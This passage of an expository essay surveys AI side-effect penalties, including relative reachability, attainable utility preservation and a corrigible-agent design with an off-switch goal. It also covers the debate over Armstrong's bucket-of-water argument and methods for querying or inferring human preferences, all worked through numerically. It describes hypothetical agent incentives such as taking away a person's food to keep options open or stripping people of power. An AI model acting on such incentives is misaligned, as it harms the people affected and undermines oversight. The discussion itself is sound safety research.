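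Relative reachability uses one goal for each state, weights the goals equally and counts only losses. AUP uses a chosen set of rewards and counts absolute differences. Krakovna and colleagues give each reward the same weight, while Turner and colleagues divide by the total value after the no-op. Unreachability also fits the formula, with reaching the baseline state as its only goal. Naiff and Goel point out that it resembles AUP with one auxiliary reward, except that this reward changes whenever the baseline does.

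For the vase, with the three states as the auxiliary goals and equal weights, the results are:

| Measure | Goals | What counts | Penalty for chipping | Penalty for shattering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreachability | the intact state | losses | 1 | 1 |
| Relative reachability | all three states | losses | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Attainable utility | all three states | losses and gains | 0.37 | 0.67 |

The last row is slightly higher because damaging the vase makes one of the damaged states more reachable. For example, chipping the vase raises the reachability of the chipped state from 0.9 to 1, and AUP adds this 0.1 to the lost reachability of the intact state.

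The formula shows that designers can make these choices independently. They could make relative reachability count gains, or make AUP ignore them. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to do as well as AUP in their tests if it used the same baseline and counted gains. So the main difference between the two methods is which goals they use, and the formula doesn't specify how to choose the goals or their weights.

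### Preparing for the next task

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues argue in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. If the agent breaks a vase while carrying a box, it can't later put flowers in the vase. They therefore treat the current task as the first of two. The second is unknown and begins in whatever state the agent leaves behind.

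In the basic version, the agent receives a bonus for being able to do the second task:

bonus = β D(s) Σ F(i) V_i(s)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is task i. Each task is to reach a particular state, and all states are equally likely to be the target. V_i(s) is the reachability of that target from s. D(s) is 1 if the current task has just ended and 1 − γ otherwise, as though the task had a 1 − γ chance of ending at every step. The weight β is the importance of future tasks relative to the current one, and Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest β that still lets the agent finish the current task. Older methods that reward an agent for being able to return to its starting state are a special case in which returning there is the only possible future task.

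The basic bonus creates a new problem by rewarding the agent for keeping things available that would otherwise be used up. If a person is about to eat a meal, all future tasks that involve the food will soon be impossible, so the agent has a reason to take the food away. Krakovna and colleagues calculate when this happens in a world with two states, which could represent a full plate and an empty one. With γ at 0.9, the agent gains by preventing the meal unless the next task is at least ten times as likely to require the empty plate as the full one.

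To remove this incentive, they add an imaginary second agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the start. The real agent gets credit for a future task only when both agents have reached the target. If the person would have eaten the food anyway, the imaginary agent can't do any task that requires the food, so the real agent gains nothing by saving it. When chance plays no part, the credit for each task is the smaller of V_i(s) and V_i(b).

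In such a world, the method gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability. The loss that relative reachability counts, max(V_i(b) − V_i(s), 0), equals V_i(b) minus the credit, which is the smaller of the two values. The agent cannot affect V_i(b), so it minimises the loss by maximising the credit. In the vase example, the average credit is 0.93 for an intact vase, 0.60 for a chipped one and 0.30 for a shattered one. Chipping the vase therefore lowers the credit by 0.33 and shattering it lowers the credit by 0.63, which equal the relative reachability penalties.

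Krakovna and colleagues proved that, in deterministic worlds, the filter removes the incentive to interfere, and left the general case to later work. Chance makes the problem harder. Suppose an open window gives the wind a 50 per cent chance of breaking a vase, and a future task requires the vase. The method simulates the imaginary agent's world separately, so if the real agent does nothing, the vase survives in both worlds with a probability of only 25 per cent. If the real agent closes the window, the probability rises to 50 per cent. The agent therefore has a reason to close the window that has nothing to do with its task. Closing a window is harmless, but by the same calculation the agent would have a reason to stop a person who might eat the food.

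The 2020 paper replaces the question of which changes are side effects with the question of which tasks might come next. The second question is easier to think about, but Krakovna and colleagues answer it by assuming that every state is an equally likely target, which doesn't realistically describe what people will want. They suggest learning the distribution of future tasks from people.

### Low impact as one rule among several

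Later researchers have kept AUP's structure but changed its components. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) allows any scoring functions in place of the auxiliary values, and adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent is working in order to limit how often bad outcomes occur.

Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes AUP one part of a larger design for a corrigible agent, meaning one that lets people correct it or shut it down. The design gives an AI assistant five separate goals, in order of priority: wait for human approval, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, have a low impact and do its task. The assistant maximises a weighted sum of the five, and the gaps between the weights are meant to stop the task from outweighing any of the safety goals.

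Turner and colleagues assumed that the agent knows the state of the world, but Nayebi's assistant can only assign probabilities to possible states. For each auxiliary utility, which scores every state between 0 and 1, the assistant calculates the expected score under its current beliefs and under the beliefs it would have after acting. The penalty is the average absolute difference between the two. AUP compares the best scores the agent could go on to achieve, whereas this penalty compares the scores of the states themselves. It therefore measures what remains possible only if the designers build that into the scores, as Nayebi does with a utility that equals 1 when the off switch works and 0 when it doesn't.

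Nayebi proves that the best policy under these goals is corrigible, and that an assistant that has learned the goals imperfectly will rarely violate them. Both results depend on strong assumptions, including that doing nothing leaves the world exactly as it is. In a world where clocks run and people move about, the penalty would include changes the assistant did not cause.

The proof also requires a large weight on the low-impact goal. If the task is worth between −1 and 1 and the smallest penalty above zero is 0.01, that weight must be more than 200 times the task's. In the notation u − μR, μ must be above 200, so no gain on the task can justify even the smallest penalty. The proof further assumes that the assistant always has a truthful option with no penalty. These requirements are much stricter than Krakovna and colleagues' penalty, which they designed so that a robot could still break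 eggs for an omelette.

For tasks with many steps, the proof needs a discount factor below 1/3 even in the most favourable case, and below about 0.005 if the smallest penalty is 0.01, unless the designers cap the rewards. Turner and colleagues used 0.996 in their experiments. A low discount factor also weakens the guarantee over time. At a discount factor of about 1/3, Nayebi's upper limit on the probability of failure is almost 30,000 times higher for ten rounds than for one, so the limit is informative only if the errors in learning and planning are extremely small.

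A perfectly corrigible assistant will still carry out a harmful task if its human supervisor approves everything. To show that people benefit overall, Nayebi therefore has to assume a vigilant supervisor who switches the assistant off whenever its action can be expected to do worse than a shutdown. He says that estimating the AUP penalty from a language model's internal representations works for chats of about 4,000 tokens, or a few thousand words, but that agents that use tools for hours would need richer data. He also describes extending the penalty to robots and code-writing systems as unfinished work.

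The proofs don't depend on which auxiliary utilities the designers choose. They would still hold if those utilities scored the brightness of the night at the South Pole and left out everything people care about.

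## What does the bucket of water show?

All of these measures require someone to choose a list of features, a set of utility functions or a set of auxiliary goals. Some researchers hoped for a *value-agnostic* measure, one that uses no information about what people want. In August 2019 Armstrong used the bucket of water to argue that no such measure can work, and Turner, Krakovna and others replied in the comments on his post.

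### One kick, three buckets

According to Armstrong, whether the robot could undo its kick depends on what people care about. If they care only about the rough quantity of water, the robot can undo the kick by dipping the bucket back into the pool. If they care about the exact balance of salts, which is slightly different in the pool, restoring it takes a lot of difficult work. If they care about the specific molecules that were in the bucket, nothing can undo the kick.

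Armstrong then describes three buckets. One holds plain water, another holds water carefully balanced for an industrial purpose, and the third holds water from the last bath the owner's adored husband took before he died. All three could look the same to the robot's cameras, and the water could splash into the pool in the same way each time.

Armstrong thinks that, strictly speaking, almost every action is irreversible and permanently closes off many possibilities. When people call an action reversible, they mean that they can get back to a state similar enough to the old one that they don't care about the difference. Judging whether an action is reversible in this everyday sense requires some idea of what people care about.

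### The kick in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how this affects the robot's choice under the unreachability penalty, which measures how hard it is to get back to the baseline. The robot receives a reward of 1 on arrival, γ is 0.9, and μ is 0.5. The route through the pool takes 5 steps, so u is 0.9⁵, or 0.59. The way around takes 10 steps, so u is 0.35. If restoring the bucket would take n steps, R is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The description of the world leaves out the robot's position, so going around the bucket doesn't change that description and has no penalty.

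| What people care about | Steps to restore the bucket | R | u − μR if the robot kicks | u − μR if it goes around | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 3 | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.35 | kicks |
| Salt balance | 50 | 0.995 | 0.09 | 0.35 | goes around |
| The very molecules | impossible | 1 | 0.09 | 0.35 | goes around |

The robot makes a sensible choice each time, although the physical event is the same in every row. But this works only because somebody supplied the right number of steps, which depends on what counts as restoring the bucket. If the designers had told the robot to track only the quantity of water, R would be 0.27 for every bucket, and the robot would kick the widow's bath water into the pool. If they had told it to track the molecules in the bucket, R would be 1 each time, and the robot would detour around plain water.

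Changing μ would not help, because no value makes either robot kick the plain water and spare the bath. A robot that tracks only quantity kicks every bucket if μ is below about 0.89 and none if μ is higher. For a robot that tracks the bucket's molecules, the threshold is about 0.24.

### The argument in premises

Armstrong's argument can be set out in five premises:

1. In full physical detail, almost every action is irreversible, so a useful measure must treat some different states of the world as the same.
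2. Which states count as the same depends on what people care about.
3. A value-agnostic measure has no information about what people care about, so it must give the same penalty for kicking any of the three buckets.
4. A good measure must distinguish them, because kicking the bucket may be forbidden, allowed or required, and only human preferences decide which.
5. The robot cannot solve the problem by always going around, because a robot that avoided everything that might be a disaster by some standard would never act.

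Armstrong concludes that any measure of irreversibility or low impact must include some part of human preferences.

He added the fifth premise to the post during the discussion, after Turner pointed out that the robot could leave the bucket alone. A kick is required when people don't care about the water and the kick achieves something valuable. Both conditions depend on judgements about what matters to people.

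### Would it be safer always to go around?

Armstrong had argued for the fifth premise earlier in 2019, in *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient*. He imagines scientists who announce that they have built a low-impact AI with only four possible outputs. Three turn on a green, a red or a blue light. The fourth either starts a nuclear war or turns on a yellow light, and the scientists can't remember which.

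Whether an AI counts as low-impact depends on the utility function used to measure its impact. Someone could write down a utility function that gives a modest positive score to an hour without a yellow light in the room, and an astronomically large negative score to an hour with one. By that standard, a nuclear war has less impact than the light, even though it seems obvious that an AI that can only turn on a yellow light is low-impact and one that can start a nuclear war is not. Armstrong agrees that this would be a very stupid utility function, but it is a possible one, so an AI that had to be low-impact for *every* utility function would have to respect it.

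He also gives a less artificial example, a benevolent utility function that gives very little weight to the future. Under that function, any delay would be a disaster, even one for the sake of caution, because people are suffering while the AI holds back.

This is a convincing argument against a ban on every action that some utility function would count as a disaster. Most impact measures use a penalty instead of a ban, so the robot can still act when its task is worth more than the penalty. In the pool example, suppose the description of the world includes every molecule of air and water. Walking around the pool also disturbs the air irreversibly, so R is 1 for both routes. Kicking the bucket is then worth 0.59 − μ, the detour is worth 0.35 − μ, and standing still is worth 0. Whatever is in the bucket, the robot kicks it if μ is below 0.59 and stands still if μ is above 0.59, so it never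 takes the detour.

A penalty that counts every physical difference can therefore fail in two ways. The robot may do nothing, as Armstrong expects, or it may behave as if it had no penalty, because the penalty is as large for the careful route as for the careless one. Either way, the first premise holds, and the designers must leave some differences out of the penalty.

### Is physical change the wrong thing to measure?

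Turner replied to Armstrong that the whole framing was wrong. He agreed that it would be very hard to look at the world and work out what it means for people to be minimally affected, but insisted that AUP is not meant to do this. AUP is based on what the agent could achieve, and Turner said that literal reversibility hardly matters for it.

Armstrong answered with one of Turner's own examples, in which an agent with randomly chosen utility functions took more care around a block. With the bucket and the pool, randomly chosen functions might or might not include some that depend on the salts or the exact molecules. The robot may preserve a bucket for no reason if they do, or kick one that it should have preserved if they don't.

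Turner thought that a reasonably farsighted agent would go around the bucket anyway, because kicking it affects most attainable goals. He saw no real risk in leaving the bucket alone. He also argued that nobody needs to decide whether molecules count, since designers can define AUP's rewards in terms of what the agent senses. His concern was that the agent might catastrophically take power away from people, leaving them unable to get it to do what they want.

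Armstrong conceded that going around the bucket does no harm in this example. But he wrote that kicking the bucket is sometimes fine, and that kicking its "metaphorical equivalent" is sometimes necessary.

Krakovna then suggested that the talk of molecules and reversibility was distracting them from the main objection, that a value-agnostic measure can't detect whether the water is valuable to someone. She told Turner that if the designers use human preferences to choose AUP's auxiliary goals, then AUP isn't value-agnostic, and he and Armstrong should agree. If the designers don't use human preferences, she said, AUP may give the same penalty for kicking a treasured bucket as for kicking a worthless one.

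Turner had claimed that AUP doesn't depend on how the agent represents the world. Krakovna replied that this holds only for representations that preserve the distinctions that people's true values depend on. A representation that records only the quantity of water, for example, can't capture the widow's loss. Without access to people's values, nobody can guarantee that the agent is using a suitable representation. Armstrong called this an excellent summary. Turner also praised it but said they had a deeper disagreement about what impact measures need to achieve.

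That disagreement matters for the fourth premise. The measure has to distinguish the three buckets if it must prevent every side effect that someone would mind, but losing the bath water is a tolerable mistake if it only has to stop an AI from taking over. The bucket example shows that AUP can fail to prevent side effects that people mind. It gives little reason to think AUP would fail to stop a takeover, because a takeover would affect the agent's prospects for almost any ordinary goal.

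AUP can also resist the stupid utility function better than Armstrong's argument suggests, because it averages changes over many goals. Suppose an agent has 1,000 auxiliary goals, all on the same scale. If the yellow light ruins one of them and a nuclear war ruins 900, the average losses are 0.001 and 0.9, so one absurd goal can't outweigh the rest. The fifth premise is therefore too strong for a measure that averages, though it applies to any measure that takes the largest change over all conceivable utility functions.

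But averaging works only if the list of goals is reasonable. If the list contained every conceivable utility function, each one under which the war was a disaster would have a counterpart under which the yellow light was a disaster. Counting the possible futures would not necessarily distinguish the two either, because rubble may have as many possible arrangements as a city if every arrangement of particles counts as a separate state.

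A reader of *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* thought that an AI would probably not take such absurd utility functions seriously, because it would learn to describe the world in natural categories. The reader added that programming-language researchers often get decent results on problems that are provably unsolvable in general. Armstrong replied that this was his point, since someone must at least partly define what makes a utility function "reasonable". The reader answered that an informal definition could still justify confidence in a good outcome, though perhaps not enough to put the chance of failure below one in a billion.

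### Valuable things are useful for many goals

Michael Cohen, another commenter on Armstrong's post, suggested that AUP might protect the more valuable bucket without any information about human preferences. Most utility functions, he argued, don't depend on particular atoms, so a new bucket of water with the same salts is about as good as the old one. If the mixture is expensive to recreate, losing it sets back every goal that requires it by roughly the cost of recreating it. If the mixture has little economic use, losing it sets back fewer goals. AUP should therefore penalise the loss of an expensive and useful mixture more than the loss of a cheap one. Cohen added that he was very unsure whether AUP works in this intuitive way.

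An invented example supports him on the industrial water. Suppose an agent has 100 auxiliary goals, each worth 1 if completed immediately and 10% less with each step it takes, and 30 of them use what is in the bucket. With the bucket full, each of those 30 takes one step and is worth 0.9. If the water is plain, kicking the bucket over adds three steps for refilling it, and the value of each falls to 0.66. The average loss across all 100 goals, which is the agent's penalty, is 0.07. Now suppose there is a factory next to the pool, and the 30 goals are to make products that need the balanced water. Remaking the mixture takes 50 steps, so the value of each goal falls almost to zero, and the average loss is 0.27. The penalty is nearly four times higher, although nobody has told the agent that people want these products.

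The husband's bath water doesn't get the same protection, because the agent would treat it almost exactly like plain water. It is ordinary water, so the 30 goals that use water can still be met with a refill. Even if one more of the 100 goals requires the original molecules, the average loss rises by only 0.009, from about 0.07 to 0.08.

Armstrong didn't answer this comment, but his bath example already shows the limits of Cohen's argument. It works for things that are valuable because they are useful for many purposes, but not for something that is irreplaceable to one person and useless to everyone else, such as a keepsake or a grave.

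### Can physics tell which changes matter?

Donald Hobson, also in the comments on Armstrong's post, tried to separate important changes from unimportant ones by their physical consequences. He began with the idea that some descriptions of the world are better than others for making predictions. When someone shakes a box of sand, the sand's mass and average speed help predict what will happen soon after, but a scrambled code computed from the position of a single atom does not. In a solar system, the positions and speeds of the few massive bodies remain useful for prediction for a long time, whereas those of random specks of dust soon become much less useful.

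Hobson's proposed test gives the robot one hour to act and a second hour in which it could try to reverse what it did. The action counts as reversible if the robot could use the second hour to bring all the good descriptions close to what they would have been if it had done nothing. The robot doesn't actually have to reverse anything.

To apply this to the bucket, he supposed that someone will later pour the water into a nuclear reactor, which will blow up if the salts in the water are slightly wrong. The robot could kick the bucket and refill it from the pool without anybody noticing. The new water would look the same, but the reactor would explode and change the level of radiation in the atmosphere, which features in many good descriptions of the world, so the kick counts as irreversible. If someone was going to throw the water into the pool soon anyway, the kick makes no large difference,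 and the robot may kick the bucket.

Armstrong compared this to entropy. Physicists group microscopic arrangements that they treat as the same for practical purposes into "macrostates", and a reversible action is one that returns the world to the same macrostate. But people want different groupings for different purposes. If they need any liquid, the robot could replace the water with purple-tinted alcohol. If the bucket holds the husband's bath water, any change to the contents is irreversible. Armstrong asked whether Hobson meant people to judge which effects are significant.

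Hobson said that he did not, and suggested two simpler rules. Under one, an action and its reversal should make no difference worth tracking in the robot's model of the world. Under the other, the robot should not *knowably* affect large amounts of energy. It could still shuffle a well-shuffled pack of cards, even if something enormous later depended on their order. It wouldn't need to guard against causing a hurricane by accident, because it would be equally likely to prevent one. But if it worked out how to cause a hurricane by twitching its elbow in exactly the right way, it would not be allowed to. Nor would it be allowed to set off nuclear weapons or build a tiny self-copying machine that would consume the Earth.

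These rules cover many of the disasters people most fear from a powerful AI, without anyone having to list them in advance. Hobson has therefore shown that the third premise is too broad. Even if the plain water and the reactor water are identical, a value-agnostic measure can detect the difference in their surroundings.

Energy is still an unreliable guide to what matters. Erasing the only copy of a novel takes less energy than boiling a kettle. Steering a hurricane from one empty stretch of ocean to another could take as much energy as steering it into a city. The widow's grief hardly changes any large physical quantity. Another problem with the rule about differences "worth tracking" is that information is valuable only in relation to some goal, which somebody would have to choose.

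Hobson called his first proposal a rough sketch. He wouldn't have been surprised if something like it worked, or if nothing did. Armstrong did not reply to the two simpler rules.

### Some preferences, but not all

Krakovna agreed with Armstrong about value-agnostic measures but thought that designers could already supply the missing information through parts of an impact measure, such as the weight μ. If the robot has to put out a fire at the other end of the pool, the designers should choose a low μ. In the numerical example, with μ at 0.05, kicking even an irreplaceable bucket has a value of 0.54 and going around has a value of 0.35, so the robot runs straight through.

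A low μ makes the robot willing to kick any bucket, so it doesn't help the robot distinguish the husband's bath water from plain water. To make that distinction, Krakovna suggested weighting the states that the agent can reach or the utility functions that it can satisfy. Suppose the designers multiply R by a weight w between 0 and 1. With μ back at 0.5, the robot would spare an irreplaceable bucket if w were above about 0.48 and kick it otherwise. The designers could give the bath water a weight of 1 and the molecules of plain water a weight close to 0.

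Krakovna thought an AI might infer these weights from the way people have arranged the world, so people wouldn't necessarily have to supply them by hand. She also didn't think an impact measure had to be value-agnostic, as long as it required less information about human preferences than learning everything people value would.

"Then we are in full agreement," Armstrong replied. He holds that low impact requires some human preferences, because of arguments like the one about the bucket, but not all of them, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as low impact. For example, he had written in *Simplified preferences needed; simplified preferences sufficient* that people of every political, moral and cultural persuasion would accept that a low-impact AI should not needlessly smash vases but may disturb the convection currents in the room, even if they disagree about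 what a good society looks like. He argues that finding a suitable set of utility functions for an impact measure is therefore strictly easier than defining everything a benevolent AI should pursue.

Armstrong reports that people in the field don't often dispute his formal argument, but consider it relatively unimportant. They expect that finding the right mathematical framework is most of the work and that someone can add the right utility functions later. After many failed attempts of his own, Armstrong thinks choosing the utility functions is much harder than everything else. He describes this as an intuition and hopes the others are right.

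He also warns that a model's assumptions can conceal the choice. Researchers who build a small test world with a vase but no convection currents have already decided that the vase matters and the air doesn't. An agent with random auxiliary goals may then protect the vase and seem to need no information about human preferences. The success of random goals in Turner and colleagues' experiments is therefore weak evidence that a value-agnostic measure would work outside such worlds.

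### What the argument rules out

In a later interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, Krakovna said that it is probably impossible to construct a measure that is both value-agnostic and useful in the way people want, and credited the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah with the point. A value-agnostic measure could prevent the AI from doing any damage by forbidding every action, but then nobody would have a reason to build the AI.

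She mentioned the bucket as one example of the problem, though she wasn't sure how much she liked it. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, had offered a different example. A butterfly that flaps its wings may change all the weather on Earth a year later, but this probably shouldn't count as a side effect, whereas deliberately sending a hurricane into a major city should. Filan asked how the two cases differ, other than that people care about one of them. Part of the difference is that nobody can predict how the butterfly will affect the weather. But predictability doesn't distinguish a hurricane deliberately sent into the city from one deliberately sent out to sea.

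The hurricane and bath water examples both suggest that a value-agnostic measure can detect whether a change is large, predictable or hard to undo. This will often be enough to flag a catastrophe, but the measure can't reliably distinguish harmful changes from others of the same physical size. Armstrong's argument therefore refutes the idea that a measure could identify every harmful side effect without any information about people. It doesn't refute impact measures in general, because designers can add that information. It also leaves open whether a value-agnostic measure could prevent a takeover while keeping the AI acceptably useful, which is closer to Turner's aim.

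Krakovna told AXRP that human preferences could enter a measure through the description of the world, the weights, or both. She would make the description as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference that matters to people. If somebody prefers green vases to red ones, the description has to include colour, but it can probably leave out the positions of the molecules in the glass. She thought a good enough description might make the weights unnecessary, but wasn't sure.

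The bucket example suggests that designers would often need to choose both the description and the weights carefully. Suppose the description records whether the husband's bath water is still in the bucket and whether a certain leaf by the pool is still whole, because somebody cares slightly about the leaf. Under relative reachability with equal weights and γ at 1, an agent that destroys either one rules out half of the states it could otherwise have reached, so R is 0.5 in both cases. The description determines whether a loss counts, but only the weights can make the bath water count for more than the leaf.

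Adding preferences also weakens the original case for low impact, which was that nobody would have to write down what people value. Krakovna said in the interview that learning enough about preferences for an impact measure might be no easier than learning human values in general. She thought a separate term for impact might still make the AI's goal easier to interpret, because people could see which part of it was there to keep the impact low.

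Armstrong's claim that a partial set of preferences is enough is more convincing for vases than for his own third bucket. Almost everyone agrees that a robot shouldn't throw away a widow's last reminder of her husband. But a robot that has learned this rule can't apply it without knowing that the water came from his bath, and nothing about the water would reveal that.

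## Where could the missing human preferences come from?

The widow knows where the water came from, so she could put the bucket on a list before the robot starts, or answer when the robot asks about it. The robot might also guess from the way people have treated the bucket, or leave it alone until somebody explains what it is for. Researchers have worked on all these ideas, mostly in small simulated worlds.

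### Lists written by hand

Long before Armstrong's first posts, Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, gave a planning program two kinds of rule about harm. In one of their examples, a user tells a software robot to bring disk usage below 90 per cent, and the robot succeeds by deleting irreplaceable documents.

A *dont-disturb* rule names a condition that no step of the plan may break. For the disk, every file must either still exist or have a copy on tape. Deleting a document would break this rule, so the planner can copy the document to tape first or look for another way to free up space. If there is no other way, it refuses the order. A *restore* rule is weaker, because its condition only has to hold again once the plan is finished. For example, the robot may open a drawer as long as it closes the drawer afterwards. The user's order overrides a restore rule but not a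 dont-disturb rule.

Someone who knew what was in the three buckets could write a dont-disturb rule for the bath water, a restore rule for the salts in the industrial water, and no rule for the plain water. But the rules allow no compromises. In terms of u − μR, a dont-disturb rule works like an infinite μ, while a restore rule works roughly like a μ so small that it only decides between plans that do equally well on the task. If the robot could reach a fire only by disturbing the widow's bucket, it would have to let the fire burn. Weld and Etzioni left open how to handle such trade-offs and how many eggs a robot may break to make an omelette. They also assumed that the robot knows everything relevant about the world, that nobody else changes anything, and that every action has a predictable result.

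Anything missing from the list gets no protection. *Worrying about the Vase*, a 2018 post by Turner (writing as TurnTrout), who later developed AUP, reversed this default. It proposed *whitelisting*, in which designers list the changes an agent may make and penalise all others. The agent divides what it sees into objects and estimates the probabilities of what each object is. If it drops a vase, most of the probability for that object moves from "vase" to "shards". Unless the whitelist permits that change, the penalty grows with the amount of probability moved. Designers could build the whitelist from videos of acceptable changes. In 100 randomly generated grid worlds, an agent with a whitelist reached its goal every time without side effects at reasonable levels of sensor noise, while an ordinary agent broke more than 80 vases.

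A gap in a whitelist makes the agent miss opportunities rather than cause harm. If one forbidden change were blocking many good plans, the agent could ask people to permit it. But a whitelist treats all three buckets the same. If it permits turning a full bucket into an empty one, the robot may kick all three. If it doesn't, the robot has the same reason to spare each of them. A whitelist can also miss damage that leaves an object's label unchanged. Topping up the industrial bucket from the pool would ruin the salts, but there would be no penalty because the object would still be a bucket of water. Turner gives the similar case of passing a powerful magnet over a hard drive. He doubted that whitelisting would keep working for very capable AIs, and one reader thought it would help with housecleaning robots but not obviously with superintelligence.

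A list of prohibitions also gives an agent no goal to pursue. *RLVP* (2026), which penalises agents for verifiable faults in how they carry out a task, found that training on the penalty alone reduced task success to zero in every run. It therefore keeps the task reward as the main signal and adds a credit for doing the right thing. Agents learned to comply more slowly without this credit.

### Asking the owner

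Zhang, Durfee and Singh, in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (2018), let the agent ask about side effects before it acts. In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as it safely can. The shortest route crosses a clean carpet, and other routes involve opening a door or moving boxes that may hold something fragile. The user knows what is in the boxes but the robot doesn't, as in the bucket example.

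The robot sorts the features of its world into those it may change, those it must not change, and those it is unsure about. Unless the user says otherwise, it treats the uncertain ones as forbidden. Asking about all of them would burden the user, so the robot first works out which answers could affect its plan. It starts by planning as if it may change every uncertain feature. The best route then dirties the carpet, so the robot adds the carpet to its list of questions. Next it plans as if the carpet were forbidden. The best route now moves a box and opens a door, so it adds those to the list, and it continues until no new features turn up. One of the three boxes isn't moved in any best plan, so the robot never asks about it.

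If the user will answer only a few questions, the robot chooses them by *minimax regret*. The regret of a question is how much worse the robot does after asking it than after asking the best alternative. The robot works out each question's worst-case regret and picks the question with the smallest.

The earlier pool example illustrates this if the robot can ask only one question. Before any penalty, kicking the bucket is worth 0.59 and the detour 0.35. Suppose the owner has already approved the detour, and a third route, across a carpet, takes 7 steps and is worth 0.48. If the robot asks about the carpet, the worst case is that the carpet is off limits but the bucket would have been fine. The robot then takes the detour when it could have had 0.59, so its regret is 0.24. If it asks about the bucket, the worst case is that the bucket is off limits but the carpet would have been fine, and its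 regret is 0.13. The robot asks about the bucket because the worst-case regret is lower.

The widow says no and the owner of the plain water says yes, so asking can distinguish buckets that look identical, without anyone having to foresee the problem. But the robot can only ask about features in its description of the world. If that description records only the amount of water, the robot will ask whether it may change the amount. The widow might agree, not realising that the robot plans to replace her husband's bath water with water from the pool.

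Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 1,500 random layouts of a six-by-six grid with ten carpets. The method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and it needed far less computation when the robot could ask about several features. The tests scored questions by calculated regret, so they don't show how well people would answer them. In the worst case, the number of plans to compute doubles with each additional relevant feature.

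The method is meant to improve on a plan the robot already knows to be safe. For a robot with no such plan, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) presents a later algorithm that asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe plan or proves that none exists.

The robot still can't learn from a yes or no how bad a side effect would be. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) has the agent learn whether each action in each state causes no side effect, a mild one or a severe one. The agent chooses which situations to ask about and what form of feedback to request, to gain as much information as possible. Such answers could supply the weights Krakovna wanted. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) combines learning from feedback with changing the surroundings instead of the robot; at the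 pool, for example, the owner could move the bucket.

### What an unbroken vase reveals

People leave evidence of their preferences wherever they live and work. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine that Alice sends a robot to a purple door and forgets to mention the fragile vase in the way. Alice has been walking around the room for some time, and the vase is still whole. If she had ignored it, she would most likely have broken it by now, so she probably cares about it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020), which treats the state of the world as one kind of human feedback among many, gives the example of a spotless carpet beside a paved path. If nobody has walked on the carpet, the robot should probably keep off it too.

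The method of Shah and colleagues turns this into a calculation. Let f(s) be a list of features of a state, such as the number of broken vases, and let θ be the weights Alice puts on them, so that her reward is θ · f(s). The method assumes that she usually picks the best action when it is much better than the others and acts almost at random when the differences are small. For any θ, the robot can then calculate how likely her behaviour was to produce the state s₀ that it sees on arrival:

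p(s₀ | θ) = Σ over possible pasts of p(past, s₀ | θ)

The robot doesn't know what Alice did, so it simulates everything she could have done and adds up the probabilities of the pasts that end in s₀. It then adjusts θ step by step to make s₀ more likely. Finally, it adds the inferred reward, in place of −μR, to a weighted task reward.

An upright bucket can be strong evidence that someone cares about it. Suppose a person who didn't care would knock it over on half of her trips through the pool, and a person who did care would knock it over once in 100 trips. The chance that the bucket is still upright after ten trips is about 0.1 per cent if she doesn't care and 90 per cent if she does. An upright bucket is therefore more than 900 times as likely if she cares.

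Shah and colleagues compared their method with three others in small worlds they designed to show its strengths and limits. One of the others penalises any change to the features the robot first observes, and another is relative reachability.

| World | Task reward only | Penalty for any change | Relative reachability | Inferred preferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
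| Moving toy train | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples to harvest, no task given | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, task mentions the train | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, task omits the train | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase that Alice never passed | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

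The battery worlds show why it helps to know which changes people want. The train stops unless someone replaces its battery, and one of the two spare batteries is already gone when the robot arrives. The robot infers that Alice wants the train to run, so it delivers the other battery. Both penalties count using up the battery as a side effect, even though Alice would welcome it.

In the last row, the vase stood far from any sensible route between Alice's starting point and her destination. She would have left it whole whether or not she cared about it, so the robot could infer nothing about her preferences from the intact vase, and broke it. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it also considered routes on which she could have broken the vase, and so avoided it.

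A bucket in a quiet corner would have the same problem. From an upright bucket beside a busy pool, the robot could infer that somebody wants it upright, but not whether she values the bucket, the salts or the molecules. The history of the water might help. If people regularly empty every other bucket in the house but have left this one untouched since the husband died, it is probably special. But the robot can only use this evidence if its features include the age of the water, and Shah and colleagues wrote their features by hand. They also assumed that the robot already knows how its world works. Their method also can't infer preferences that people did nothing to satisfy, such as the preference for oxygen in the atmosphere.

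*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) replaced the hand-written features with learned ones and trained models to simulate people's actions backwards in time. Given a single state, its algorithm could reproduce a specific skill in a physics simulator. This result supports the inference method more than its use against side effects, because imitating a skill is a different test from leaving a vase alone.

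### Waiting to be told

The robot could also keep its options open until someone tells it what matters. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, describe this as a game between a person who knows the true reward function and an assistant that knows only how probable each candidate is. At some random moment the person reveals the true reward function in full, and the assistant then pursues it as well as it can. The question is how the assistant should act before then.

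If the person has the same probability p of speaking at every step, the assistant should act as if its reward in state s were

(1 − p) r̄(s) + p E[V_i(s)]

and discount later rewards by (1 − p)γ instead of γ. Here r̄(s) is the average reward of the state over all the possible goals, and E[V_i(s)] is the average of how well the assistant could do from there once it knew the goal. Turner and colleagues prove this and show that it leads to the same behaviour as

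r̄(s) − (p / (1 − p)) E[V_i(b) − V_i(s)]

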